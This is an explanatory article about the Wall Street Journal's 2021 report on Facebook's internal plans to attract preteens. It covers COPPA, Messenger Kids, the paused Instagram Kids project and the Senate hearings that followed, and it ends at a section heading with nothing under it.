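# The Wall Street Journal's 2021 report on Facebook's plans to attract preteens

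## What was the report, and what rules and products did it concern?

On 28 September 2021 The Wall Street Journal published a story by Georgia Wells and Jeff Horwitz about Facebook's interest in children under 13, the minimum age for an account on Facebook and on Instagram, which Facebook owns. Using internal company documents, they reported that teams at Facebook had for years been planning ways to attract these children, and that the plans went beyond the projects the public knew about. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, denied in a statement to them that the company knowingly tried to recruit people too young for its apps. The story (the preteen report, for short) also ran on Fox Business as *Facebook’s effort to attract preteens goes beyond Instagram kids, documents show*. Facebook took its present name, Meta, a month later.

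### The Facebook Files and their source

The preteen report came two weeks into the Facebook Files, a Journal series based on leaked internal documents. The series began on 13 September, the date on Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Wall Street Journal publishes the Facebook Files* (2021). The first story was about XCheck, an internal programme that gave privileges to celebrities, politicians and other prominent users, and the second followed within a day, as Dugan noted in *What Facebook is hiding from us* (2021).

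That next story, *Facebook Knows Instagram Is Toxic for Teen Girls, Company Documents Show* (Wells, Horwitz and Seetharaman, 2021), appeared on 14 September. It quoted a March 2020 slide in which Facebook's researchers wrote that 32% of teen girls said Instagram made them feel worse when they already felt bad about their bodies. Among teens in the company's research who reported suicidal thoughts, 13% of those in Britain and 6% of those in the United States traced these thoughts to Instagram. The researchers also found that most teenagers could manage the effects of comparing themselves with others on the app. Two of the researchers told the Journal that some studies were small and that cause and effect was unclear in some findings.

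Wells and Horwitz did not say in the preteen report who had given them the documents. On 3 October, Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, identified herself as a source on the CBS programme *60 Minutes*. She had secretly copied tens of thousands of pages of internal research before leaving the company in May 2021, according to the CBS News transcript, *Whistleblower*. The Journal then confirmed that Haugen was the key source for the series, as Stelter reported in *We need to admit reality, Facebook whistleblower says* (2021). A key source may not be the only one, so although every document in the preteen report probably came from her, this is not certain.

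The Journal received one employee's selection of documents, made in a hurry and with a reporter's questions in mind. Haugen worked on civic misinformation, not on Instagram or products for children. *Facebook Whistleblower Frances Haugen and WSJ Reporter Jeff Horwitz Reflect* (2022), Hendrix's transcript of an onstage conversation between the two, records their account of how she chose the documents. Horwitz visited her in Puerto Rico during her last weeks at the company, when she was looking through systems well outside her own work. He said he could never tell her to do a particular thing but that he had been pushing her, and Haugen credited his questions with showing her what the public would want to know. Children were not her main worry; she told Horwitz that the disclosures were about people dying in countries where Facebook is, in effect, the internet. None of this is a reason to think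 the documents false, but the selection might leave out relevant ones.

Horwitz had come to the Journal from the Associated Press. He led the reporting on the Facebook Files, which won a George Polk Award and a Gerald Loeb Award, according to the OPC Foundation's *Jeff Horwitz joins Reuters in the new role of Tech Investigations Reporter*. Wells, who also shared the byline on the 14 September story, covers the uses and abuses of social media from San Francisco, according to *Georgia Wells*, her entry in a journalist directory. Horwitz later moved to Reuters, where in August 2025 he revealed internal rules that had allowed Meta's AI chatbots to hold "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. That story is among those collected in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*, the page for the beat-reporting prize the pair won in 2026.

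### Why the line falls at 13

The age limit follows a line that Congress drew in 1998 in the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA). The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, wrote the detailed rule, which took effect in April 2000. The agency's staff explain the rule in *A Guide for Business and Parents and Small Entity Compliance Guide*, which does not bind the commissioners. The guide says Congress chose to protect only children under 13 because marketers can take advantage of young children especially easily, and because such children may not understand how giving out personal information online affects their privacy and safety.

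COPPA gives parents control over the data companies collect from their children. FTC staff say it will not stop a child from seeing pornography, and these rules do not establish that social media becomes safe at 13.

Wells and Horwitz oversimplified the law when they wrote in the preteen report that it "forbids data collection on children under 13". A company may collect such data if it posts a clear privacy policy, notifies the parent directly and, with limited exceptions, obtains "verifiable parental consent", for instance through a signed form, a card payment, a phone call to trained staff or a check of government ID. The parent can afterwards see the data, have the company delete it and refuse further collection. The company may keep the data only as long as it needs it, and may not require a child to provide more than is reasonably necessary for an activity.

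COPPA defines personal information so broadly that a social network could hardly operate without collecting it. The definition includes names, photographs, recordings of a child's voice, and identifiers, such as a cookie number, that can be used to recognise a user over time and across different sites. A court can impose a penalty of up to $53,088 for each violation. Both the FTC and the states can enforce COPPA, and the states' power to do so is part of the background to the federal lawsuit that state attorneys general filed against Meta in October 2023.

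### What a company has to know

These duties apply from the start to a company whose service is "directed to children", but a company with a general-audience service owes them only once it has "actual knowledge" that it is collecting personal information from a child under 13.

Actual knowledge is a narrower idea than it sounds. The operator of a general-audience service does not have to ask anyone's age. If it does ask, and asks neutrally, it may rely on the answer even when the answer is false. An 11-year-old who types in an earlier birth year can therefore get an account without the company breaking COPPA. (Neutrally means, for example, letting the user enter any month and year of birth. A box to tick next to "I am over 12 years old" does not qualify, and FTC staff advise against wording that encourages children to lie.)

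The company gains actual knowledge when, for example, a parent tells it that a child has an account, or a responsible employee sees a post in which a child gives her age. It must then get the parent's consent or delete the child's information. If nobody at the company notices the post, the company may not have actual knowledge.

FTC staff frame the test around a particular visitor. On that reading, general evidence that children use a service would not be enough by itself. Wells and Horwitz cited a 2020 Pew Research Center survey in which 11% of 9-to-11-year-olds said they used Instagram and 6% said they used Facebook. Such figures show that some children use the apps but do not identify any of them. This creates an awkward incentive, because a company that looks less closely at its users' ages may have fewer duties towards them.

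### Banning children and building for them

The operator of a general-audience service may bar children, as Facebook and Instagram do in their rules, but the operator of a service directed to children may not. That operator must usually treat every visitor as a child and give them COPPA's protections. The rule makes an exception for a "mixed audience" service, which targets children but not as its primary audience. Its operator may ask users their age and apply the protections only to those who report being under 13, but it still may not turn those children away.

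To decide whether a service is directed to children, the FTC considers its subject matter, any animated characters or child celebrities, its advertising, and evidence of who uses it and whom the company intends it for. A ban on children in the terms of service does not settle the question. In 2021 the rule referred to evidence of the intended audience only in general terms. The eCFR's *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule (COPPA Rule)*, the government's online edition of the regulation, reflects amendments of April 2025 and now lists specific kinds of evidence, including marketing plans and the age of users on similar services.

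Internal planning documents could therefore matter legally if they showed that Facebook meant its main apps for children. Plans for a separate children's app are weaker evidence of that. COPPA allows a company to study preteens or design something for them, as long as it follows the rule when it collects their data online. Wells and Horwitz's preteen report described what Facebook wanted and how much of that it had kept private, but did not accuse the company of violating the Act.

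### Messenger Kids and Instagram Kids

Two Facebook products for children come up in the preteen report, and they are easy to confuse. Only one of them was in use.

Messenger Kids, a video-and-chat app for ages 6 to 12, launched in 2017 as Facebook's first product made specifically for children. It relies heavily on parental controls, and Facebook describes it as meeting the legal requirements on data collection, which for such an app means going through the parents. In 2019 the company said that a design flaw had allowed children using the app to enter group chats with strangers. This was especially serious for Messenger Kids because parental controls were the main difference between it and ordinary messaging. Wells and Horwitz mentioned the flaw in one sentence and did not say how many children it had affected.

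Instagram Kids is the common name for a version of Instagram that Facebook planned to build for children aged 10 to 12. Instagram's own rules made them too young for ordinary accounts, though COPPA would have let the company open accounts for them with their parents' consent.

The plan was public by March 2021, when members of Congress criticised it at a hearing and Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, defended it. Wells and colleagues recounted that when he was asked whether the company had studied the app's effects on children, he answered, "I believe the answer is yes."

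At a Facebook event that June, Mosseri said the company hoped to build a version of Instagram designed for children because they could already lie about their age to get onto the main app. His argument was consistent with the law at the time. A child who gives a false birth year appears to the company to be a teenager and gets none of COPPA's protections, whereas an app directed to children would have to involve parents. But children already on the main app would not necessarily move to a more restricted one.

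State attorneys general also objected to Facebook's plan for a children's version of Instagram, but Mosseri said in the 14 September story that the company was still working on it. That story made the plan harder to defend, because the app was meant for children younger than the girls in Facebook's own studies.

### The sequence in September 2021

Facebook paused Instagram Kids one day before the preteen report appeared, so publication did not cause the pause. The company did know the story was coming, since Mosseri and a spokesman, Andy Stone, both supplied statements for it. Wells and Horwitz did not say when they first asked for comment.

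- **14 September:** The Journal publishes its story on Instagram and teenage girls.
- **27 September:** Mosseri announces the pause in work on Instagram Kids.
- **28 September:** The Journal publishes the preteen report.
- **30 September:** A Senate subcommittee holds a hearing on Instagram and young people, which lawmakers had called for after the 14 September story.

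## What did the internal documents say about children under 13?

Most of the documents in the report concern products Facebook might build for children, and only one deals closely with preteens already posting on Instagram. The documents Wells and Horwitz quoted date from 2017 to 2021. Over roughly that period, Facebook's researchers ran more than a dozen studies of which products might appeal to preteens, what preteens thought of rival apps and what worried their parents. The company also commissioned strategy papers on the long-term business preteens could bring. In a 2021 document, an employee described the company's product work for preteens as "big bets".

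### Messenger Kids and the children who outgrew it

When Facebook launched Messenger Kids in 2017, it hoped that children would move on to its other products. "Our ultimate goal is messaging primacy with U.S. tweens," an employee wrote, adding that this might help the company win teenagers too. (Facebook uses "tween" to mean a child aged 10 to 12.) Wells and Horwitz gave no date for the line but quoted it beside their account of the launch, so it probably dates from 2017. The aim was commercial, but tweens could lawfully use the app. Tech Brew's *Meta’s what-if for tweens* (2026) reports that, according to Meta, Messenger Kids was partly informed by brainstorms about products for under-13s, which surfaced in a 2016 draft presentation.

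In 2017 the company's market researchers found that children's interest in Messenger Kids tapered off after the age of 10, although Facebook meant the app to serve them until they were 12. Tweens thought of Facebook as a product for old people and were not yet interested in Instagram, which the researchers said focused on "self-presentation". Tweens were interested in Snapchat, which the researchers considered funny, silly and seemingly made just for this age group. The researchers also warned that tweens regarded signing up for social media as "a given".

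Facebook was therefore weakest with the children for whom it later planned Instagram Kids, though Wells and Horwitz did not quote anyone at the company making that connection. Norring (2026), a campaigning parent, quotes another 2017 study in *Testimony*, her statement to a Senate subcommittee. In that study, company researchers wrote that "Instagram sells itself" to children of 11 and 12.

A confidential 2018 paper noted that children as young as six were already online. It said Facebook could not ignore this and had "a responsibility to figure it out". The next quoted line is "Imagine a Facebook experience designed for youth." The excerpt is too short to tell whether this meant a separate app or some form of Facebook itself. Employees discussed a product called "Tweens on Facebook" in February 2018, according to *Unsealed Court Documents Show Teen Addiction Was Big Tech’s “Top Priority”*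 (2026), a list of court exhibits from The Tech Oversight Project, a campaign group.

### The playdates presentation

In 2019 a Facebook team interviewed children to find out whether they used Messenger Kids when they were together in person. In a presentation called "Exploring playdates as a growth lever", meaning a way to gain users, the team asked whether Facebook could "leverage playdates" to spread the app among children. Hamilton quotes the phrase in *Leaked Facebook docs show the company saw pre-teens as an 'untapped' audience*. Most of the children did not use the app when they were with friends, according to The Week's summary of the Journal's story, *Facebook tried to gauge whether they could encourage kids to use its*. Parents were wary of the idea of using playdates to spread the app.

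SiliconANGLE's *Facebook responds to leaked documents about exploring the kids’ market* (2021) reported that Facebook replied on its website the same day. In *Explaining the Research We Do to Support Families* (2021), the company called the wording "an insensitive way to pose a serious question" and said the team had wanted to understand how families used Messenger Kids to improve it. It added that virtual playdates on the app had become a lifeline for many families during the pandemic.

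The reply's point about the pandemic is irrelevant because the team had asked about children in the same room in 2019, before the pandemic began. The rest of the reply is partly right, since the team did study how children used the app. But it also wanted to know whether playdates could attract more children, and it mentioned growth in the title. Wells and Horwitz did not report that Facebook ever acted on the idea.

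### Six age brackets, and a post about products from age six

In a 2020 document, an employee asked, "Why do we care about tweens?" and answered that they were "a valuable but untapped audience". Wells and Horwitz did not say who wrote this or why. The word "untapped" is surprising because these children had been able to use Messenger Kids for about three years, but it fits the finding that they lost interest in the app after age 10.

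In 2021 a senior researcher presented colleagues with a new way to think about designing products for children. Facebook then had two kinds of product, one for everyone aged 13 or over and a messaging app for children. The researcher proposed tailoring features to six age brackets instead, on a slide with the title "where we've been, and where we're going":

- young kids, from birth to 4
- children, 5 to 9
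- tweens, 10 to 12
- teens, 13 to 15
- late teens, 16 to maturity
- adults

Wells and Horwitz called the chart a blueprint for introducing the company's products to younger children. Andy Stone, the Facebook spokesman, told them it was a taxonomy of the stages of childhood for internal discussion. In its own post, Facebook said the age brackets were those of the Age Appropriate Design Code, a British code on children's data, and that "where we're going" referred to the direction of industry and policymakers, not to its product plans. The company said the context of the internal note made this clear, but did not quote that context.

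The brackets closely resemble those in the British code, which run from birth to 5 and from 6 to 9, then split at the same ages as the slide. The bracket for babies and toddlers is therefore weak evidence that anyone at Facebook wanted to build something for them. But another document suggests that Facebook was planning products around its age brackets, even if it took them from a regulator.

In October 2021, NBC News reported on that document, an internal blog post from April. Slashdot's *Leaked Documents Reveal Facebook is Targeting Children as Young as 6* reproduces long passages of the NBC story. The post announced a "major investment" in young people and a team to make "safer, more private, experiences for youth". Its author wrote that Facebook had historically not designed many of its products for under-13s, and that this was going to change. The diagrams showed proposed groups for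 ages 6 to 9 and 10 to 12, next to the existing ones for early teens, late teens and adults. Facebook planned to tailor features to each stage, according to The Express Tribune's *Documents indicate Facebook plans to lure 6-year-olds* (2021).

Some retellings claimed more than the quoted passages support. LeBlanc, in *Leaked Document Reveals Facebook’s Plans to Target Kids as Young as Six*, described a plan to recruit kindergarten-age children to the company's main site. The trade paper Computing, in *Facebook wants to target children as young as 6 to expand its*, reported that Facebook aimed to offer all its products to under-13s. But an employee who writes about designing for younger children may mean separate versions with parental controls, as the company said Instagram Kids would be.

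Josh Golin, who runs the children's advocacy group Fairplay, told NBC that Facebook wanted "a pipeline of lifetime users". The post had said that the work "prioritizes the best interests of the child". Facebook could have had both motives, and its own figures show why its desire for lifetime users would have been strong.

### Why Facebook wanted preteens

The number of American teenagers using Facebook each day had fallen by 19% in two years and would probably fall by a further 45% by 2023, according to one of the documents that Wells and Horwitz cited. If the second percentage applies to the users who remained after the first fall, Facebook expected to keep about 45 of every 100 daily teenage users it had started with. LeBlanc gives the past fall as 13%, with the same forecast. At the time, about five million American teenagers logged on to Facebook each day and 22 million to Instagram,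 according to the 14 September story in The Wall Street Journal (2021). Facebook was also losing young adults, who found it "boring, misleading and negative", in the words of a November 2020 document that Fortune (2021) quoted.

Instagram was in a better position, but its researchers were worried. In a March 2021 review for Chris Cox, Facebook's chief product officer, they found that Instagram still saturated the teenage market in developed countries, but that its users were posting much less and teenagers were spending two to three times as long on TikTok as on Instagram. *Facebook and Instagram fret over losing teens to Snapchat and TikTok* (Hackett and Harty, 2021) summarised New York Times reporting on a 2018 document in which an employee had already described the loss of the "pipeline" of young users as an "existential threat" to Instagram. The article also noted that Instagram had spent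 $390 million on advertising, mostly to win young teenagers.

TikTok and Snapchat were further ahead of Instagram among children too young to be allowed accounts on any of them. In the 2020 Pew survey, 30% of parents of 9-to-11-year-olds said their child used TikTok and 22% said Snapchat, at least double the share for Instagram. Pew surveyed only the parents, who may not know about every account, but Wells and Horwitz wrote as if the children had answered for themselves.

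Facebook planned to lead young people from one product to the next as they grew up. Children would start with Messenger Kids and later move to Instagram, and Facebook hoped that Instagram's young users would eventually take up Facebook too. In a November 2020 presentation, employees imagined one day pitching Facebook to them as the "Life Coach for Adulting". The plan didn't require children to join Instagram before 13, since the company could hope to keep them on Messenger Kids until then. But many had lost interest in Messenger Kids by 10, which gave rivals up to three years to win them over.

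Parents told Facebook's researchers that they felt most comfortable with their children using the original Facebook product, but tweens thought it was not for them. One 11-year-old boy thought it was for old people, by which he meant people of about 40. A team studying preteens set a three-year goal of working out how to give young people social-media products built just for them. The team thought half of the challenge would be reaching the children and the other half would be persuading their parents that the products were safe.

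The team also wrote about benefits to children, mainly easier contact with friends and family. Other teams had more specific ideas: quizzes and games for tweens who found it hard to start a conversation, ways to bring up unexpected content, and automatic signals of which friends were free to interact. These seem like ordinary product ideas, and the published descriptions don't suggest that Facebook meant to add them to Instagram for children under its age limit.

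### The study of older siblings

One study is harder to reconcile with that limit. Early in 2021, a user-experience researcher posted a document about household dynamics to Facebook's internal message board. The researcher had found that teenagers often inspired younger relatives to join Instagram, but also often advised tweens not to share too frequently or post things they would regret. One tween told the researcher that their sister had said a picture had to be perfect, and that they didn't know how to take a perfect picture.

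A parent might welcome such advice, at least about regret and oversharing, but the researcher saw a possible problem for Instagram and wanted to know whether teenagers had this influence "at scale". The researcher wrote that if teenagers commonly discouraged preteens from sharing, it would have near-term and longer-term implications, since "preteens are the next generation coming onto the platform". The presentation listed teenagers' concern about oversharing among the "myths" about Instagram.

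The mention of the near term suggests that the researcher already valued what preteens posted, at a time when Instagram's rules barred them from having accounts. The researcher may instead have been thinking of 12-year-olds about to turn 13, or of the children's version of Instagram that the company was planning. But the tweens in the study were apparently already getting advice about what to post, and Wells and Horwitz didn't quote the researcher suggesting that they shouldn't have been posting at all.

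A presentation that became public in February 2026, in the litigation over social media and young people, seems to draw on the same research. According to *Meta Outlines Economics of Addiction Business Model* (2026), by the Tech Oversight Project, a campaign group, Instagram's researchers identified older siblings' warnings about oversharing as a "problem" and explored ways to undermine them through product design and content ranking, which decides what users see first. If that is accurate, the presentation goes further than the preteen report, in which the researcher only proposed to find out how common the warnings were. But the group quoted only the word "problem" from the passage. "Explored" could mean anything from a worked-out change to the feed to a line in a list of ideas, and the group did not claim that Instagram made any such change.

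Reuters gives some independent support for the wider description. According to its story in DZRH News, *Meta users survey found 19% of young teens on Instagram report seeing* (2026), a Meta researcher recommended focusing on teenagers because they are "catalysts" for their households and influence how younger siblings and parents use the app. The document is dated 20 January 2021 and became public in the same month as the presentation. Its date and subject match both the sibling study and the campaign group's account, so all three probably describe the same research, though perhaps different versions of it. The recommendation makes the study's commercial purpose clearer than the Journal's excerpts did.

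### Studying, building and recruiting

In a statement to Wells and Horwitz, Adam Mosseri said it was no secret that social-media companies try to understand how teens and preteens use technology, and that Facebook of course wanted to appeal to the next generation. But he called it a "false assertion" that the company knowingly tried to recruit people too young for its apps. Whether the documents contradict him depends on which of three activities they describe: studying children, building products that children may lawfully use, or drawing them onto Instagram or Facebook before they are 13.

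The evidence that Facebook studied children is the strongest, and the company did not dispute it. It includes a dozen or more studies, among them the 2017 market research, the playdate interviews and the sibling study. COPPA does not forbid such research, and some of it could have improved Messenger Kids for the families who used it.

The evidence that Facebook wanted to build products for children under 13 is also strong. It includes the aim of "messaging primacy" among tweens, the 2018 paper, the three-year goal, the ideas for games and quizzes, and the April 2021 post. The age-bracket slide is weaker evidence because Facebook's explanation of it is partly plausible. Facebook dismissed the preteen report as an attempt to "recycle previous reporting", since the public had known about Messenger Kids for four years. The public did know about that app, but the internal plan was to design many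 more of the company's products for children under 13.

Only the sibling study bears directly on whether Facebook sought to draw preteens onto its main apps early, and it does not prove that the company did. The researcher worried that preteens might share less on Instagram and did not, in the published excerpts, propose signing them up. The description of tweens as an "untapped audience" could mean an audience for either a children's app or the main ones. None of the excerpts records a decision by an executive to seek users under 13 for Instagram or Facebook, so they do not contradict Mosseri's denial. They show that employees saw commercial value in reaching children before that age.

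Mosseri supported his denial by saying that the company had removed more than 600,000 accounts in three months for breaking its age rules. Two days later, Antigone Davis, Facebook's head of safety, told the Senate that the removals took place from June to August 2021, on Instagram alone, and covered accounts "unable to meet our minimum age requirement" (Davis, 2021, *Testimony of Antigone Davis*). The removals are evidence that Instagram was enforcing its rule, but also that a great many children were getting past the sign-up page, although some of the accounts may have belonged to older people who could not prove their age. Without an estimate of how many underage accounts remained, nobody can tell from the figure whether Instagram was catching most of them or very few.

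Readers of the preteen report could not check much of this, because Wells and Horwitz published excerpts rather than the full documents. They gave no sample sizes for the company's studies, so the finding that interest in Messenger Kids fades after 10 might rest on thousands of children or on a few dozen. They also often left out how senior an author was. The review for Cox was plainly written for an executive, and the age brackets came from a senior researcher, but the 2020 line about an "untapped audience" could have come from an employee at any level. NBC's document had the same limitation, because the author's name was blacked out in the copy that went to Congress, as Computing noted. Without knowing an author's position, readers could not tell whether a one-sentence quotation was a junior researcher's remark or a strategy that executives had approved.

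## Why was Instagram Kids paused, and how did lawmakers react?

Facebook kept working on Instagram Kids through six months of objections from campaigners, members of Congress and most state attorneys general. It paused the project only after the Journal published the company's own research on teenage girls. That story is the most likely reason for the pause, although Mosseri did not give it as one, and the company also faced a Senate hearing three days later.

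### The campaign against the app

BuzzFeed News revealed the plan on 18 March 2021. On 5 April, Democratic Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal and Democratic Representatives Kathy Castor and Lori Trahan wrote to Zuckerberg about it. In the letter, which Senator Markey's office (2021) published, they cited a flaw that had let children on Messenger Kids into chats with strangers. They saw little reason to trust Facebook with another children's app if it could not protect children on its existing one. They also cited research linking social media to distress among young people, but conceded that one statistic did not necessarily show cause and effect. Their most practical objection was that if Facebook wanted fewer under-13s on Instagram, it should work on that directly.

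The lawmakers asked the company 14 questions, many of them requests for promises about the app's design. They wanted no "like" buttons or follower counts, no beauty filters, no push alerts, no influencer marketing, and no automatic transfer to the main app when a child turned 13.

Ten days later, 36 organisations and 64 experts called on Facebook to drop the plan in a letter organised by the Campaign for a Commercial-Free Childhood, now called Fairplay. They argued that children of 10 to 12 who already had Instagram accounts would probably not move to a "babyish" version, so the true audience would be other children (Fairplay (2021) hosts the text). Fairplay's press release, *Health Advocates Ask Facebook to Scrap Planned Instagram for Kids* (2021), predicted that the real target would be much younger children without accounts, and its director, Josh Golin, spoke of 7-year-olds. According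 to Bloomberg Law's *Children’s Advocates Urge Zuckerberg to Scrap Instagram for Kids* (2021), the signatories also saw a commercial motive, because the app would give Facebook valuable family data and a new generation of Instagram users.

In its reply to the four lawmakers on 26 April, Facebook (2021) promised that no version of Instagram for under-13s would carry ads. It said the work was at a very early stage, had no set timeline and would take many months. Most of the six-page reply covered existing protections for teenagers and other safety work. The company did not answer the questions about "like" buttons, filters or influencers. It also did not give a lower age limit, although the lawmakers' first question had asked for the age range and campaigners had talked about 7-year-olds.

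The lawmakers released the reply in May and urged Facebook to drop the app, saying the company had failed to "make meaningful commitments to protecting kids online", Interaksyon reported. Republican and Democratic senators questioned the plan at a Commerce Committee hearing on children's data, according to GigaLaw's *At Hearing, Democrats Urge Facebook to Abandon Instagram for Kids*.

The attorneys general had more formal power than the campaigners, since states can enforce COPPA. On 10 May, 44 of them asked Zuckerberg to abandon the app. They argued that children "are not equipped to navigate the challenges of having a social media account" (quoted in Nix and Davis, *Attorneys General ask Facebook to scrap Instagram Youth app*, 2021). Herbert Slatery of Tennessee, a Republican who led the group, cited Facebook's record on children's safety and privacy. "Let's not take their word for it,"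 he said (Tennessee Attorney General, *AG Slatery Leads Coalition Urging Facebook to Abandon Launch of Instagram Kids*, 2021).

None of this made the planned app illegal. The attorneys general of Colorado, Pennsylvania, North Dakota and Arizona (2021) wrote separately on the same day and, instead of asking Facebook to stop, asked 12 questions about how it would comply with COPPA. They asked how the company would know that a parent had given consent, rather than the child or another adult, and whether it would keep children's data from the other Facebook companies unless a parent chose otherwise. These questions were harder to dismiss than a general objection to social media, because the case for a supervised app depended on the supervision working.

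Facebook continued with Instagram Kids through the summer. On 15 September, the day after the story on teenage girls, Markey, Castor and Trahan wrote to Zuckerberg again. They asked Facebook to abandon Instagram Kids and any other new platform for children or teenagers, and to respond by 6 October (Senator Markey's office, 2021).

### What Mosseri announced

Mosseri (2021) announced the pause on 27 September in a post titled *Pausing “Instagram Kids” and Building Parental Supervision Tools*. He wrote that the company would use the time to listen to parents, experts and policymakers, and to "demonstrate the value and need for this product". He gave no date for resuming the project and set no conditions for doing so.

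Mosseri now described the app in more detail than Facebook had given Congress in April. He said it was for children aged 10 to 12 and "never meant for younger kids". Children would need a parent's permission to join, and the app would have no ads and would offer content and features suited to their age. Parents could supervise how much time their children spent on the app, whom they followed, who followed them, and who could message them.

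He also wrote that critics would take the pause as an admission that the project was a bad idea, and that they would be wrong. Facebook would keep developing parental supervision tools, but for teenagers' accounts on the main app, where parents and teenagers could opt in. In the same post he disputed the Journal's account of the research on teenage girls.

### Would a supervised version have been safer?

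Many children lie about their age to get onto apps meant for people 13 and over. Mosseri wrote that checking is difficult because children this young often have no ID. He argued that it would be better to offer them a version of Instagram that their parents could control. YouTube and TikTok already had versions for under-13s.

There is good evidence that children under 13 were already using Instagram. In June 2021, during an online event hosted by Mosseri, the Instagram star JoJo Siwa, then 18, said she had been active on the platform for almost ten years. Mosseri replied, "I don't want to hear it," according to Fox Business. The company's enforcement figures suggest that many other children were using its platforms. In the third quarter of 2021, it removed more than 850,000 Instagram accounts and 2.6 million Facebook accounts whose owners had not shown that they were old enough, according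 to written answers in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Protecting Kids Online* (2023), the official record of the September hearing.

The next step in the argument is much weaker: that these children would switch to the supervised app. Neither Mosseri nor Antigone Davis, who defended the project in the Senate, offered evidence for it. Facebook's own market research from 2017 counts against it, since children had begun to lose interest in Messenger Kids after age 10. A 12-year-old with an ordinary Instagram account would have had to give it up for an app with fewer features and a parent watching.

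The critics' prediction about newcomers also looks plausible. In the 2020 Pew survey, 11% of parents of 9-to-11-year-olds said their child used Instagram. Even if all of those children had switched to Instagram Kids, newcomers would have outnumbered them once about one in eight of the other children joined. The survey's age range doesn't exactly match the app's, but there were clearly many more potential newcomers than existing users to move.

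Many of those newcomers to Instagram would already have used other social media, however, since nearly three times as many parents in the survey reported TikTok use as Instagram use. Michigan Attorney General Dana Nessel therefore went too far in *AG Nessel Releases Statement on Paused Instagram Kids Development* (2021) when she called the claim that kids are already online "demonstrably false". She argued more convincingly in the same statement that the app would affect children who mostly had not yet encountered social media.

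Facebook's case for the app was probably strongest for families in which a parent already knew about the child's account. Davis told the Senate that eight in ten parents of children under 13 let them onto sites between the ages of 8 and 12. She named no source, and a senator cut her off before she could explain which sites she meant. Still, a parent who has given in to a child's pleading might well prefer an account with controls to an ordinary one. The app would have done little for children who hid their accounts unless Facebook also got better at finding them. In April, the four lawmakers had asked whether the company would use software to identify children on the main app and move them to the new one. Facebook replied that it was developing technology to identify them but did not say whether it would move them.

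A supervised app and stricter age checks could have worked together, so the critics' demand for direct enforcement was not in itself a reason to oppose the app. They had a stronger argument that Facebook could have shown progress on enforcement first.

### Reactions to the pause

The four Democrats who had written in April welcomed the pause but called it "insufficient". In a joint statement quoted by CBS News, they said Facebook had "completely forfeited the benefit of the doubt" on protecting young people and should abandon the project. Nessel called the pause a step in the right direction but complained that it was the only change Facebook had announced since the release of its research. Her office said the company had still not replied directly to the 44 attorneys general, almost five months after their letter.

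Golin did not believe safety had ever been the motive. In Fairplay's *Josh Golin statement on congressional hearing with Facebook’s Antigone Davis* (2021), he said the leaked documents made clear that Instagram Kids was part of a strategy to grow and to compete with TikTok and Snapchat for young users. The preteen report supports his account of the general strategy, but the published excerpts do not include a business plan for Instagram Kids itself, so his claim about the app was a reasonable inference. That inference also doesn't settle whether the app would have been safer than what children were already using.

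### Blackburn's account of the documents

The Senate subcommittee on consumer protection met on 30 September, two days after the preteen report. Blumenthal chaired it, and Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee was the senior Republican. Besides the Journal's stories, both had documents from the whistleblower, who had not yet come forward publicly. Some of what they said about the company may therefore rest on material the Journal had not printed.

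In her opening statement, Blackburn said the Journal had reported that Facebook "tried to use play dates" to attract more children to Messenger Kids. The Journal had reported only that Facebook studied the idea through interviews, not that the company had tried it.

Blackburn also said that Facebook and Instagram "encourage older teen siblings to recruit their younger siblings". Nothing in the Journal's preteen report supports this. The researcher behind the sibling study had observed that older siblings influence younger ones, which is different from the company encouraging them to recruit. Blackburn did not credit this claim to the Journal and may have had another document in mind. The closest to surface since is the January 2021 paper on teenagers as "catalysts", but Reuters did not describe any plan in it for teenagers to sign up their siblings.

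Blackburn added to the public record by reading out a company document's finding that children as young as eight were interested in digital experiences similar to those of young teenagers. She also said the company had surveyed the digital interests of 8-to-10-year-olds. Davis did not dispute the quotation, but she objected to Blackburn's use of the slide with six age brackets and repeated the company's explanation of where the brackets came from. Blackburn took this explanation as an admission that Facebook was designing for 8-to-12-year-olds, and told Davis that doing so violated COPPA. Designing for that age group does not violate the Act, which governs data collection rather than design.

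### What Davis would and would not answer

Davis, who testified by video, repeated Mosseri's case for Instagram Kids and said Facebook had paused it because "we have heard your concerns". She repeatedly cited Instagram's rule against preteens when discussing those already using it. Asked whether the company marketed to 8-to-12-year-olds, she said it did not, because they were not on Instagram. In the same answer, she cited the 600,000 removed accounts and said they all belonged to children under 13.

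Senator Ben Ray Luján asked whether Facebook or Instagram collected personal information from children under 13 without their parents' consent. Davis replied that her understanding was "that we don't since we don't allow them on our apps". Her answer avoided the question of what the company knew about children who used the apps despite the ban.

Senator Amy Klobuchar asked what Facebook would need to see before resuming Instagram Kids, and who would decide. Davis said a team would decide, with advice from parents, policymakers and experts. When Blumenthal suggested that the decision was really Zuckerberg's, Davis told him no one person made decisions like that. The company, by then renamed Meta, later contradicted her in writing to the Senate Commerce Committee. It said "Adam Mosseri will ultimately make the decision to resume," in consultation with its leadership team, but still set out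 no criteria for doing so.

Markey asked Facebook to promise, as he had in April, that any platform for children 12 and under would have no "like" buttons, follower counts or influencer marketing. Davis said the company would discuss these features with its experts. Markey, who had written rules against hosts selling products on children's television, thought the answers should have been obvious. The promise of no ads did not rule out influencer marketing, because an influencer can promote a product in an ordinary post without buying an ad from Instagram. Markey also argued that the problem was "Instagram itself" and not the lack of a safe version for children.

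Meta's written answers gave more useful information about its research than about its users. Meta said it asked both the child and a parent to sign a consent form for interviews and focus groups in the United States, and it supplied a copy of the form. It also said that an outside firm had assembled a panel of parents willing to let their children take part in research for Messenger Kids. If Meta followed these procedures, they answer one of Blackburn's main suspicions about the studies of preteens.

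Klobuchar also asked whether the company had internally estimated, in the previous 18 months, how many children under 13 had accounts. Meta did not deny having estimates, but answered that it had "limited applicable information" because it did not allow such children on its platforms. Blackburn had said that data shared with her office showed that the company had made such an estimate. Meta's reply to her described how it removes underage accounts but did not address the claim. Meta was a little clearer about money, saying it did not calculate a lifetime value for users of Messenger Kids. When Klobuchar quoted the line about tweens as a "valuable but untapped audience" and asked why they were valuable, Meta repeated most of the statement that Mosseri had given the Journal.

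### Two more hearings, and the bills

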